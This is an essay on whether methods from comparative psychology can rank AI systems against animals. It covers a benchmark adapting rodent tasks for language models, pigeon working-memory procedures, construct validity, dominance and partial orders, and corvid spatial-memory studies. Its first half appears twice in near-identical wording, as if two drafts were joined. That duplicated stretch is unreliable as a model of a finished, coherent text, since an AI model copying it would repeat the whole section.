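# Can comparative psychology rank AI systems against animals?

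## What comparative psychologists measure, and why AI is being compared with animals

Bugaud (2026) reported in *CheeseBench* that the language model Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7% success on nine tests adapted from rat and mouse experiments. The reference value for rodents, which Bugaud derived from published studies, was 78.9%. By contrast, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has often ranked today's systems below cats and rats. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that current systems do not come close to animals, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning.

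Both are ranking claims, meaning statements that an AI system is above, below or level with a given animal in some ability or in general. They may not conflict, since a maze drawn in text characters is very different from the physical world. Testing either one requires, at a minimum, measuring the same ability in the animal and the machine, and then showing that the difference in scores comes only from that ability. Psychologists who study animals have struggled with this for more than a century, even though their subjects all have bodies and appetites.

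### Comparative psychology

Comparative psychology, now usually called comparative cognition, is the study of behaviour and mind across species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses "cognition" broadly, for the mechanisms by which an animal takes in, processes, stores and acts on information. Researchers mostly cannot see these mechanisms, so they infer them from what the animal does.

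In 1882, George Romanes concluded from anecdotes about many species that nearly all of them were capable of intelligent thought. Edward Thorndike rejected the anecdotes, ran experiments, and argued in 1898 that animals learn by trial and error. Wolfgang Köhler replied in 1925 that trial and error could not fully explain how chimpanzees solved problems with tools, and that they also needed insight. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on animal cognition, most researchers now accept that animals form representations of the world, but still disagree about how much of their behaviour comes from simpler processes.

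The simpler process is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns which cues and actions go with reward or punishment. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell after it had regularly come with food. A cat in a puzzle box tries different movements until one happens to open it. Over repeated attempts, the cat makes the successful movement sooner and drops the useless ones. It may have learned only that this movement works in this box, even though it now opens the box quickly and looks as though it understands the latch.

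Researchers separate explanations like these by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. Crows, for example, drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. They may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may have been dropping nuts from a height since long before there were cars, and use roads simply because roads are hard. An observer can compare how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty. If crows just like hard surfaces, the cars should make no difference. The empty road is a control condition, a version of a test in which a rival explanation predicts a different result from the favoured one.

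Even then, the comparison can mislead. If the busy road also runs past more nut trees, crows will drop more nuts there regardless of what they know about cars. Nearness to trees is then a confound, which is anything other than the ability in question that could produce the difference in scores. Time of day and season could also be confounds. Much of the argument for laboratory studies is that experimenters can control such factors. Field researchers reply that captive animals live in unusual conditions and that their minds evolved in the wild. Most comparative psychologists want both kinds of evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

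### One experiment, from first trial to conclusion

Experimenters cannot explain a memory test to a pigeon, so they have to build the rules into an apparatus and use rewards to train the bird, which takes a long time. Delayed matching to sample is one of the simplest procedures of this kind, and *CheeseBench* includes a closely related task.

A construct is the ability a researcher wants a test to measure, as distinct from the test score. Here the construct is working memory, or one part of it. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes it as the ability to maintain a memory of a stimulus over a short delay.

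*Aniracetam does not improve working memory in neurologically healthy pigeons*, a drug study, sets out a typical version. The bird faces three holes in a row, and has already learned to peck at coloured discs for wheat. A trial goes like this:

1. A red or a green disc, the sample, appears in the central hole. The pigeon pecks it three times, which shows that it has at least faced the disc, and the disc goes off.
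2. A delay follows, with nothing to look at.
3. A red disc and a green disc appear in the two side holes, and the pigeon pecks one of them.
4. If the colour matches the sample, the bird gets 1.4 seconds of access to wheat. If not, it gets no food and a 15-second time-out. After another 15 seconds the next trial begins.

A session has 64 trials. There are two possible samples and two possible positions for the matching disc, which makes four arrangements, and each comes up 16 times. A pigeon that always pecks left, or always pecks red, will therefore be right on exactly half of the trials, so a bird that scores 85% must be using the sample somehow. Another pigeon study, *Plasticity in D1-Like Receptor Expression Is Associated with Different Components of Cognitive Processes*, also randomised the order of the colours so that the birds could not learn a fixed sequence.

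Training starts with no delay because a bird that fails with a five-second delay might have forgotten the colour or might never have grasped that matching earns the wheat, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the *Plasticity* study, the birds had to reach 80% correct in at least three sessions at zero delay before the experimenters lengthened the delay. Once a bird has passed that stage, a fall in accuracy at longer delays looks like forgetting.

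A pigeon's published score follows months of rewarded training, which is easy to overlook when one reads only the final percentages. In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, birds that already knew how to match colours shown side by side needed an average of 43 more sessions and 1,987 trials to reach 90% correct with delays of zero and then half a second. Getting them to a five-second delay took a further 214 sessions and 14,545 trials, though this stage was also harder because it added signals for "remember" and "forget", and half of the trials were "forget" trials.

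If a well-trained bird does well after a five-second delay and worse after ten, it can retain something about the sample, but it is less clear what. *Exploring boundary conditions of the single-code/default strategy in pigeons* examines one simple possibility, in which the bird remembers only one of the samples and gives a default answer whenever it remembers nothing. With two colours, the bird could remember only red and answer green otherwise, which would take half the memory.

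*The Differential Outcomes Effect in Pigeons (Columba livia)* reports an experiment on what pigeons remember during a delay. The birds saw a picture of either a flower or a skater, and had to choose the matching answer after the delay. One group got wheat for every correct answer. The other group got wheat for a correct answer after the skater, but only the light of the food hopper after the flower. A bird in the second group could choose correctly by remembering whether to expect food, without remembering the picture. Comparing the groups helps show which kind of information the birds retain.

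Experimenters have to redesign the procedure for each species. The monkeys in *Neuropsychology of cognitive aging in rhesus monkeys* lifted an object to find food in a well beneath it, waited behind an opaque screen, and then chose between that object and a new one. The food was under the new one, which makes this a non-matching task. The objects came from a pool of 800, the pairs changed on every trial, and the delay rose from 10 seconds to 600. The pigeon and monkey tests differ in their stimuli, rule, delays and food, but researchers intend them to measure the same ability. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, recommends the same approach for AI, with the ability kept fixed and the task adapted to the subject. It also acknowledges that specialists still argue over whether adapted tasks measure the same ability across species.

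### From a score to an ability

That argument is about construct validity, a term from psychology for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell complains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI benchmarks mostly lack it, because high scores on them are poor predictors of what a system can do in the real world.

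Psychologists use matching to sample without a delay to test whether an animal grasps the relation "same" regardless of which pictures it sees. Vonk and Jett (2018) tried to train bears on this task. The bears could learn which pictures predicted reward and extend this to similar pictures, but they struggled to extract a general rule that held for any picture. If an experimenter had used only a few familiar pictures and rewarded some more often than others, a bear could have scored well by associative learning, and the test would have had poor construct validity as a measure of understanding sameness.

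Scores can also be too low for mundane reasons. In early tests of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, researchers put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and the researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes later work which found that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

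Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. The dogs performed poorly despite being competent. The most famous example of the opposite error is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums but was responding to cues people gave it unknowingly. Researchers therefore need control conditions before they credit an animal with an ability because of a high score, and a better test before they deny it because of a low one. A single percentage is weak evidence of competence, whether it is the dogs' score or Claude's 86.7%.

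### The AI systems in the comparison

"AI" in these comparisons covers three rather different kinds of subject.

Language models such as Claude learn by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Developers then adjust them, for instance by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. Many now read images as well as text. A language model has no body, so a tester who wants to put one in a maze has to describe the maze to it. Bugaud drew each maze or chamber as a grid of text characters and let the model reply with moves (forward, turn left, turn right or stay). Bugaud told the model to maximise reward and gave it some general advice on strategy, but did not mention what earned the reward. The model could also write itself notes of up to 500 characters. It could learn from one moment to the next only through these notes and a short record of its recent moves.

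A second kind of system is an agent trained in a simulated world by reinforcement learning, a technique originally inspired by research on animal learning. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. LeCun describes the hard part as working out which of many earlier actions led to the reward. The simulated world may be a simple grid or a three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps and food. Bugaud included one small agent of this type. It succeeded on 98% of trials in the operant chamber, where it had to press the correct lever. It succeeded on 100% in the shuttle box, where it had to change compartments when a signal warned of something unpleasant, but scored zero on the spatial mazes.

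Robots are the third kind, and their situation is closest to an animal's because they have to move real objects. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes the research summary of one example, V-JEPA 2-AC. Its developers trained it on video, including less than 62 hours of robot footage, to predict what follows from an action. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories, picking up objects and placing them to match a picture of the goal. It had not been trained on that task or on data from those robots.

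The boundaries between these kinds are loose, since developers also use reward to train language models. But a result for one kind is weak evidence about the others. The word "AI" covers considerable differences between what LeCun discusses, understanding the physical world, and what Bugaud reports on, text mazes.

### Why animals

Animal tests are practical partly because they need no words. Bugaud points out that standard benchmarks for language models mostly test knowledge or the ability to follow explicit instructions, while a rat in a new apparatus has to work out the task for itself. In a related argument from 2020, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan and colleagues said that animals have many of the building blocks of common sense, such as a grasp of objects, space and causes, and that many well-understood experiments already exist for testing for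 them.

Voudouris and colleagues are more interested in the methods than in the animals. Tests written for people rest on assumptions about the person taking them, so they may overestimate or underestimate the abilities of other subjects. Comparative psychologists have always had to study subjects unlike themselves. This seems to me the better reason to turn to their field, or at least the one that still holds if every ranking of models against rats turns out to be worthless.

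## What comparative psychologists measure, and why AI is being compared with animals

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, averaged 86.7% success on nine tests adapted from rat and mouse experiments. The reference value for the rodents, which Bugaud derived from published studies, was 78.9%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, however, has often ranked today's systems below cats and rats. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that current systems do not come close to animals, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning.

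Both are ranking claims, meaning statements that an AI system is above, below or level with a given animal in some ability or in general. They may not conflict, since a maze drawn in text characters is very different from the physical world. Testing either claim requires, at a minimum, measuring the same ability in the animal and the machine, then showing that the difference in scores comes from that ability alone. Psychologists who study animals have struggled with this for more than a century, even though their subjects all have bodies and appetites.

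### Comparative psychology

Comparative psychology, now usually called comparative cognition, is the study of behaviour and mind across species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses "cognition" broadly, for the mechanisms by which an animal takes in, processes and stores information and then acts on it. Researchers mostly cannot see those mechanisms, so they infer them from what the animal does.

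George Romanes collected anecdotes about many species and concluded in 1882 that nearly all of them were capable of intelligent thought. Edward Thorndike rejected the anecdotes, ran experiments instead, and argued in 1898 that animals learn by trial and error. Wolfgang Köhler replied in 1925 that trial and error could not fully explain how chimpanzees solved problems with tools, and that they also needed insight. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on animal cognition, most researchers now accept that animals form representations of the world but still disagree about how much animal behaviour comes from simpler processes.

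The simpler thing is usually associative learning, that is, learning which cues and actions go with reward or punishment. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell after it had regularly come with food. A cat in a puzzle box tries various movements until one happens to open it. Over repeated attempts, the cat makes the successful movement sooner and drops the useless ones. It eventually opens the box quickly, as though it understands the latch, but it may have learned only that this movement opens this box.

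To separate explanations like these, researchers change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Crows, for example, drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. They may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may have dropped nuts from a height long before there were cars and now use roads because they are hard. An observer can compare how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty. The empty road is a control condition, a version of a test in which a rival explanation predicts a different result from the favoured one. If crows use roads only because they are hard, they should drop nuts equally often with or without a car approaching.

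Even then the comparison can mislead. If the busy road also runs past more nut trees, crows may drop more nuts there regardless of what they know about cars. Nearness to trees is then a confound, which is anything other than the ability being tested that could produce the difference in scores. Time of day and season could also be confounds. This is much of the reason for using laboratories, where experimenters can hold such factors constant. Field researchers answer that captive animals live in unusual conditions and that their minds evolved in the wild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers in the discipline want both kinds of evidence.

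### One experiment, from first trial to conclusion

Experimenters cannot explain a memory test to a pigeon, so they have to build the rules into an apparatus and teach them with rewards, which takes a long time. Delayed matching to sample is among the simplest procedures of this kind, and *CheeseBench* includes a closely related task.

A construct is the ability a researcher wants a test to measure, as distinct from the score. Here the construct is working memory, or one part of it. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes the construct as the ability to remember a stimulus over a short delay.

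*Aniracetam does not improve working memory in neurologically healthy pigeons*, a drug study, sets out a typical version. The bird faces a central hole with one on each side, and has already learned to peck at coloured discs for wheat. A trial goes like this:

1. A red or a green disc, the sample, appears in the central hole. The pigeon pecks it three times and the disc goes off.
2. A delay follows, with no disc to look at.
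3. A red disc and a green disc appear in the side holes, and the pigeon pecks one of them.
4. If the colour matches the sample, the bird gets 1.4 seconds of access to wheat. If not, it gets no food and a 15-second time-out. After another 15 seconds the next trial begins.

A session has 64 trials. There are two possible samples and two possible positions for the matching disc, and each of the four combinations comes up 16 times. A pigeon that always pecks left, or always pecks red, will therefore be right on exactly half of the trials, so a bird that scores 85% must be using the sample somehow. Another pigeon study, *Plasticity in D1-Like Receptor Expression Is Associated with Different Components of Cognitive Processes*, also randomised the order of the colours so that the birds could not learn a fixed sequence.

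Training starts with no delay. A bird that fails with a five-second delay might have forgotten the colour, or might never have learned that matching earns wheat, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In the *Plasticity* study, the birds had to reach 80% correct in at least three sessions at zero delay before the experimenters lengthened the delay. After that, a fall in accuracy at longer delays looks like forgetting.

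A pigeon's published score may reflect months of rewarded training that the final percentage doesn't show. In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, birds that already knew how to match without a memory delay needed an average of 43 more sessions and 1,987 trials to reach 90% correct with delays of zero and then half a second. Getting them to a five-second delay took a further 214 sessions and 14,545 trials, though that stage was also a harder task because it added signals for "remember" and "forget", and half of the trials were "forget" trials.

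If a well-trained bird does well after a five-second delay and worse after ten, it retained something about the sample, but it is less clear what. *Exploring boundary conditions of the single-code/default strategy in pigeons* examines one possibility that would require little memory, in which the bird remembers only one of the samples and gives a default answer whenever it remembers nothing. With two colours, the bird could succeed by remembering only red and choosing green whenever it remembers nothing.

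*The Differential Outcomes Effect in Pigeons (Columba livia)* describes an experiment with two sample pictures, a flower and a skater. Some birds got wheat for every correct answer. Others got wheat for a correct answer after the skater, but only the light of the food hopper after the flower. Birds in the second group could rely on an expectation of food or no food during the delay, and choose correctly without remembering the picture. Comparing the groups helps show which kind of information the birds carry through the delay.

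Experimenters have to rebuild the procedure for each species. The monkeys in *Neuropsychology of cognitive aging in rhesus monkeys* moved an object to find food in a well beneath it, waited behind an opaque screen, and then chose between that object and a new one. The food was under the new one, a rule called non-matching. Each trial used a different pair from a pool of 800 objects, and the delays rose from 10 seconds to 600. The pigeon and monkey tests differ in their stimuli, rule, delays and food, but researchers intend them to measure the same ability. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, recommends the same approach for AI, keeping the ability fixed and adapting the task to the subject. It also concedes that specialists still disagree about whether adapted tasks measure the same ability across species.

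### From a score to an ability

That argument is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell says that most AI benchmarks lack it, because their scores poorly predict what a system can do in the real world.

Psychologists use matching to sample to test whether an animal grasps the relation "same", regardless of the pictures used. When Vonk and Jett (2018) tried to train bears on this task, the bears could learn which pictures predicted reward and extend this to similar pictures, but they struggled to extract a general rule that held for any picture. If an experimenter had used only a few familiar pictures and rewarded some more often than others, a bear could have scored well by associative learning, and the test would have had poor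 construct validity as a measure of understanding sameness.

Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. To test whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, researchers in early studies put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and the researchers concluded that dogs lacked the ability. Later work, described in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025), found that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

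Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. The dogs performed poorly even though they were competent. Researchers can also make the opposite error and credit a subject with an ability it lacks. The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums correctly by following cues that people gave without knowing it. Researchers therefore need control conditions before they credit an animal with an ability because of a high score, and a better test before they deny it because of a low one. They can conclude little from a single percentage, whether it is the dogs' score or Claude's 86.7%.

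### The AI systems in the comparison

"AI" in these comparisons can mean a language model, an agent trained by reward in a simulated world, or a robot.

Language models such as Claude learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Developers then adjust them, for instance by favouring outputs that people rate highly. Many can now read images as well as text. A language model has no body, so a tester has to describe a maze to it. Bugaud drew each maze or chamber as a grid of text characters and let the model reply with moves: forward, turn left, turn right or stay. Bugaud told the model to maximise reward and gave it some general advice on strategy, but did not tell it what earned the reward. The model could also write itself notes of up to 500 characters. During the test, it could learn only from these notes and a short record of its recent moves.

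Reinforcement learning, which was originally inspired by research on animal learning, trains agents through reward. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. LeCun explains that much of the difficulty is working out which of many earlier actions led to the reward. The simulated world may be a simple grid or a three-dimensional arena. Bugaud tested one small agent of this type. It succeeded on 98% of trials in the operant chamber, where the task is to press the correct lever, and on 100% in the shuttle box, where the task is to change compartments when a signal warns of something unpleasant. It scored zero on the spatial mazes.

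Robots come closest to an animal's situation because they have to move real objects. *AMI not AGI?* (Language Log, 2025) quotes the research summary for V-JEPA 2-AC, a system that learned from video to predict the results of actions. Its training included less than 62 hours of robot video. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories, picking up objects and placing them to match a picture of the goal. It had not been trained on that task or on data from those robots.

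Types of AI system overlap, since developers also use reward to train language models. But a language model's result in a text maze is weak evidence about a robot arm, and readers can miss the difference between such systems when a ranking claim refers only to "AI".

### Why animals

Animal tests have the practical advantage of not needing words. Bugaud points out that standard benchmarks for language models mostly test knowledge or the ability to follow explicit instructions, while a rat in a new apparatus has to work out what the task is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related argument in 2020 that animals have many of the building blocks of common sense, such as a grasp of objects, space and causes, and that many well-understood experiments already exist for testing these abilities.

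Voudouris and colleagues are more interested in comparative psychology's methods than in the animals. Tests written for people rely on assumptions about the person taking them, so they may overstate or understate the abilities of anything else. Comparative psychologists have always studied subjects unlike themselves. Their methods are probably a better reason to draw on the field than the prospect of ranking models against animals, because the methods would still be useful even if every such ranking turned out to be worthless.

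### What the field is for

Most comparative psychologists don't aim to rank species. Riley and Langley wrote in 1993 that the most important purpose of comparing species is to discover how animal minds have evolved, and Mercado, in *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, says that this goal still dominates. In *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022), for instance, the ManyPrimates consortium gave a memory task to 421 primates of 41 species. The researchers wanted to know how ancestry, ecology and social life affect short-term memory, though the results could also be used to rank the species.

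Researchers who compare scrub jays and cuttlefish also rarely ask which is cleverer. Both animals seem to remember what they ate or stored, where, and when, although their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. The comparison is interesting because similar problems in finding food may have produced the same ability twice.

When a comparison does yield something like a ranking, the ranking can be awkward. Lind, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2015), in *Animal memory*, pooled published data on delayed matching to sample and found no evidence that mammals, birds and bees differed when there was no delay. Placing bees level with mammals in general would require much more evidence than that.

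Some researchers object to the idea of a single scale. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review of 40 years of research which argued that comparative psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people. If skills do not cluster, an animal's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another, and "smarter than a rat" has no obvious meaning unless the skill is specified.

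Mercado doubts that the measurements are good enough even for the evolutionary project. In a 2018 survey, Lea and Osthaus compared dogs with wolves, hyenas, dolphins, cats and horses, and concluded that they performed similarly. Mercado takes this as a sign that current methods cannot distinguish the minds of distantly related mammals. The animals may instead really be similar in the abilities compared, and the survey's conclusion alone is not enough to show which explanation is right. Mercado also notes that dogs of different breeds, ages and lineages may differ from each other as much as species do, so a claim that some system is above or below "a dog" depends on which dogs were tested.

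## Stating the claim so that evidence could support or refute it

If "a dog" is too vague for a comparison, so are both "this AI system" and "a cat" in the claim "this AI system is below a cat." A tester has to specify much more before any result could support or refute the claim.

### What "below a cat" leaves open

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system, because scores also depend on the interface between the model and the task, which includes the input format, allowed actions, memory, prompt and number of attempts. In Bugaud's study, Claude could write itself short notes, so the same model without notes would count as a different subject in a ranking.

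The cats need just as much description. Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, tested 24 birds, six from each of four species, all caught in the wild as adults. The six Clark's nutcrackers had been in captivity for six months and had never been in an experiment. The scrub jays had been in captivity for one to five years, and three of the six had already been in other memory experiments. Rearing matters too, because captive great apes learn to point and to use sign language, while wild apes of the same species do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A statement about what "a chimpanzee" can do may therefore be true only of chimpanzees raised among people.

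The claim also has to name an ability. LeCun names two, understanding the physical world and planning, but each covers many tasks.

The claim should also specify whether it concerns best, typical or learned performance. A subject that solves a problem on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so it can solve the problem even though it usually fails. Comparing the best of ten AI runs with the average cat therefore compares best performance with typical performance.

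The amount of practice can similarly affect whether a test finds a difference between species. In Kamil and colleagues' maze, a room with holes in the floor, a bird dug up food from four holes, left for five minutes, and came back to find eight holes open. The food was now in the four new ones, so the bird had to remember where it had already been. By guessing, it would get half of its first four choices right on average. In the first five sessions, all four species were about equally accurate. In the last 15 of the 60 sessions, after some ten weeks of practice, nutcrackers were significantly more accurate than scrub jays.

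### Four claims that a test could settle

Suppose a tester has fixed all of this, with one model, one interface and twenty adult cats raised in homes. "Below a cat" could still mean any of these:

1. The system fails a particular task that the cats pass.
2. The system is worse than the cats at one ability, such as memory for places.
3. The cats dominate the system on a stated set of tasks, meaning that they score at least as well on every task and better on at least one.
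4. The system has less generality than the cats, meaning that it copes with fewer kinds of task.

Failure on one task is the easiest claim to establish. It needs a pass mark chosen in advance and enough trials to make luck unlikely. With two options, a subject that guesses will get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, and at least 16 out of 20 only about 0.6% of the time. The dogs that followed the container instead of the reward did fail the test, but a failure like theirs supports no conclusion beyond that task.

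To show inferiority in an ability, a tester needs several tasks that have little in common except that ability. Kamil and colleagues explain that in any single experiment, one species may win because of a contextual variable, which is a confound in the senses, movement, motivation or test situation that changes a species' score without a difference in intelligence. For example, the reward might suit one species better. If the same species keeps winning when the cues and required movements change, such a coincidence becomes unlikely. If its lead disappears when the apparatus changes, the claim becomes doubtful.

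A dominance claim needs a score on every task in the set, and the tester has to fix the set before seeing the results. Otherwise anyone can produce dominance by dropping the tasks that contradict it. A single well-controlled task on which the order reverses refutes the claim. Mercado describes bottlenose dolphins that performed a recognition task by echolocation almost without error, day and night, for more than two weeks, and remarks that by the standards of research on people this should be impossible. If people do fail at an equivalent task, humans do not dominate dolphins on any set that includes it, though hardly anyone would conclude that dolphins have the wider range of abilities.

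A claim that one group is more general than another can hold even if the ranking reverses on some tasks. Imagine that the cats pass 17 of 20 kinds of task and the system passes nine, including one that every cat fails. The cats don't match or beat the system on every task, but they pass nearly twice as many kinds. To support the claim, a tester would have to say which range of tasks the 20 represent, how they were sampled from it, and what counts as a pass. To refute it, a critic would need more than one counterexample; they would need to show that the count changes with a more representative sample of tasks. The g factor, a statistical factor that accounts for positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, is a different way to summarise scores and relies on its own assumptions.

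### Total and partial orders

A ranking puts things in an order, and there are two sorts. In a total order, any two subjects are comparable, so one is above the other or they are level. Weight gives a total order of a rat, a cat and a horse. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking at all. Dominance gives only a partial order, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Subject | Colour memory | Place memory | Getting round a barrier | Mean |
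| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Rat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.47 |

The AI system dominates the rat because it scores the same on the barrier task and higher on the other two. The cat also dominates the rat, but neither the cat nor the AI system dominates the other. It would be a mistake to call those two level on the basis of their equal means. They are very different from each other, and their means are equal only when each task gets exactly one third of the weight.

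If place memory keeps a third of the weight and some amount *d* moves from the barrier task to colour memory, the AI system's weighted mean exceeds the cat's by 0.8*d*. If the same weight moves the other way, the cat leads by 0.8*d*. Even a slightly unequal weighting of those two tasks therefore decides the order. The scores contain no information about which weighting is right, and someone who cares about robots, for example, will give the barrier task more weight.

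Averages also depend on how difficult each task is, which is partly an accident of design. *Sex Differences in Spatial Memory in Brown-Headed Cowbirds* reports that cowbirds did better on a test of place memory than on one of colour memory, but notes that the colours may have been harder to tell apart or less memorable. If an experimenter made the barrier task in the table easier, the scores on it might rise to 0.5 for the AI system, 0.9 for the cat and 0.5 for the rat. The order within each task would not change, but the AI system would now average 0.77, ahead of the cat at 0.73. Dominance avoids this problem because it uses only the order within each task. This is its main advantage, although dominance is hard to achieve.

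Scores also have errors around them, which makes "at least as well" harder to establish, because finding no significant difference between two subjects doesn't show that they are level. At the end of training in Kamil and colleagues' maze, nutcrackers did not differ significantly from pinyon jays, nor pinyon jays from scrub jays, nor scrub jays from Mexican jays. Treating each of these results as a tie would make all four species level, yet nutcrackers were significantly better than scrub jays and Mexican jays, and pinyon jays were significantly better than Mexican jays. A tester who wants to claim a tie has to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as one, then collect enough data to rule out a larger gap.

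Noise can produce false reversals as well. Suppose subjects A and B are equally good at each of 20 tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring A the winner. The chance that A wins at least one of the 20 by luck is 64%. A single reversal in a long list of tasks therefore needs repeating before anyone uses it to reject dominance.

### Four species of food-storing birds

Kamil and colleagues' maze was part of a long programme of research on birds of the crow family that bury pine seeds in Arizona. Balda and Kamil review the programme in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on their stored seeds to survive the winter, while western scrub jays and Mexican jays depend on theirs less. Balda and Kamil predicted that the birds with the greater need would remember places better. After a week, nutcrackers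 and pinyon jays recovered their own seeds more accurately than scrub jays, and the maze gave broadly the same order.

These results could also mean that nutcrackers are cleverer in general, or just better suited to laboratories. To check this, Olson and colleagues tested all four species on memory for colour, then tested the same birds in the same chamber on memory for place (*Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, 1995).

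In the colour test, a red or green spot appeared on a screen. The bird pecked it, went to the other end of the chamber to peck a yellow light, and then chose between a red spot and a green one. It got food if it chose the colour that differed from the first spot. Once a bird had learned this, the experimenters added a delay, which grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct choice and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each error. These changes balance when a bird is right two times in three (0.1 × 2/3 = 0.2 × 1/3), so the delay should settle near the longest at which the bird can be that accurate. The place test followed the same procedure, except that the bird had to choose the spot in the new location.

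The nutcrackers did far better on place than all three species of jay, which did not differ from one another. Pinyon jays and Mexican jays did best on colour, and nutcrackers and scrub jays did worst, but no difference between species was statistically significant.

Balda and Kamil argue that general intelligence, or being at ease in a laboratory, would have produced the same order in both tests, so both explanations can be ruled out. The design suits this purpose because the birds, the chamber and the rule stayed the same. But the argument holds only if the colour test was sensitive enough to reveal any advantage nutcrackers had. A significant gap in one test and a non-significant gap in another do not by themselves show that the two gaps differ. The direct check is to compare the size of the nutcrackers' lead on place with that of their lead, or deficit, on colour.

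The experiment is also weaker evidence against dominance than it appears, because the jays' lead on colour could be due to chance. If the two species are actually equal on colour, nutcrackers still dominate the jays on this pair of tests, because dominance allows ties. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that a large lead in one kind of memory will reappear in another.

Balda and Kamil noticed that the two species with the best colour scores live in permanent groups, and suggested that social life may require certain cognitive abilities. The differences in scores were not significant, so they give this suggestion little support. In a more recent study described by Oregon State University, Kelsey McCune and colleagues expected group-living Mexican jays to outperform the mostly solitary California scrub-jays on a food puzzle in the wild, but the scrub-jays learned just as well.

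A clearer reversal occurs within spatial memory. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, also used a radial maze in an open room, where some food locations changed between trials and others stayed fixed. This time scrub jays and pinyon jays did better than nutcrackers. Taken at face value, this means that nutcrackers do not outperform scrub jays on every test of spatial memory. They may still have better spatial memory overall, since they led in seed recovery, in the earlier maze and in the chamber. But that conclusion now depends on how much weight each test deserves and whether some contextual variable explains the odd result. Macphail and Bolhuis (2001), in *The evolution of intelligence*, go further and dispute that species have evolved specialised memories of this kind.

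### The ladder of species

Part of the appeal of "below a cat" comes from the old idea that animals stand on a single ladder with people at the top. This idea, the *scala naturae*, goes back to Aristotle, and psychologists in the 1960s still wrote about higher and lower animals on a "phylogenetic scale". William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this habit in their 1969 paper *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*.

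Their objection concerns ancestry, and Russ Dewey's introductory psychology textbook illustrates it with the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Living species are the tips of a branching evolutionary tree. Cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats, and each lineage has kept evolving separately for millions of years. A series of living animals therefore does not show how intelligence developed, and there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

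Psychologists took the paper as a serious blow. Tolman (1989) recalls it as announcing that the field's evolutionary ambitions were misplaced, and says that two years later another author declared the "fall of comparative psychology". But Gary Greenberg, replying to later criticism from the pair who wrote the paper, argues that evolution brings improvement, treats complexity as a sign of progress, and wants to keep a modified *scala naturae* made of levels of organisation. Anyone defending this view would still have to specify how to measure complexity and show that it predicts what animals can do.

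Hodos and Campbell's argument removes a reason for expecting a ladder, but it does not show that abilities cannot be ordered. Rats, cats and horses can be ordered by weight although none of them descends from another, and one species might outperform another on every fair test anyone devises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wings evolved separately in three groups, from long fingers in bats, forelimbs in birds and outgrowths of the exoskeleton in insects. One could still measure how far or how fast each animal flies. Any such order has to come from measuring one ability at a time, not from positions in the family tree.

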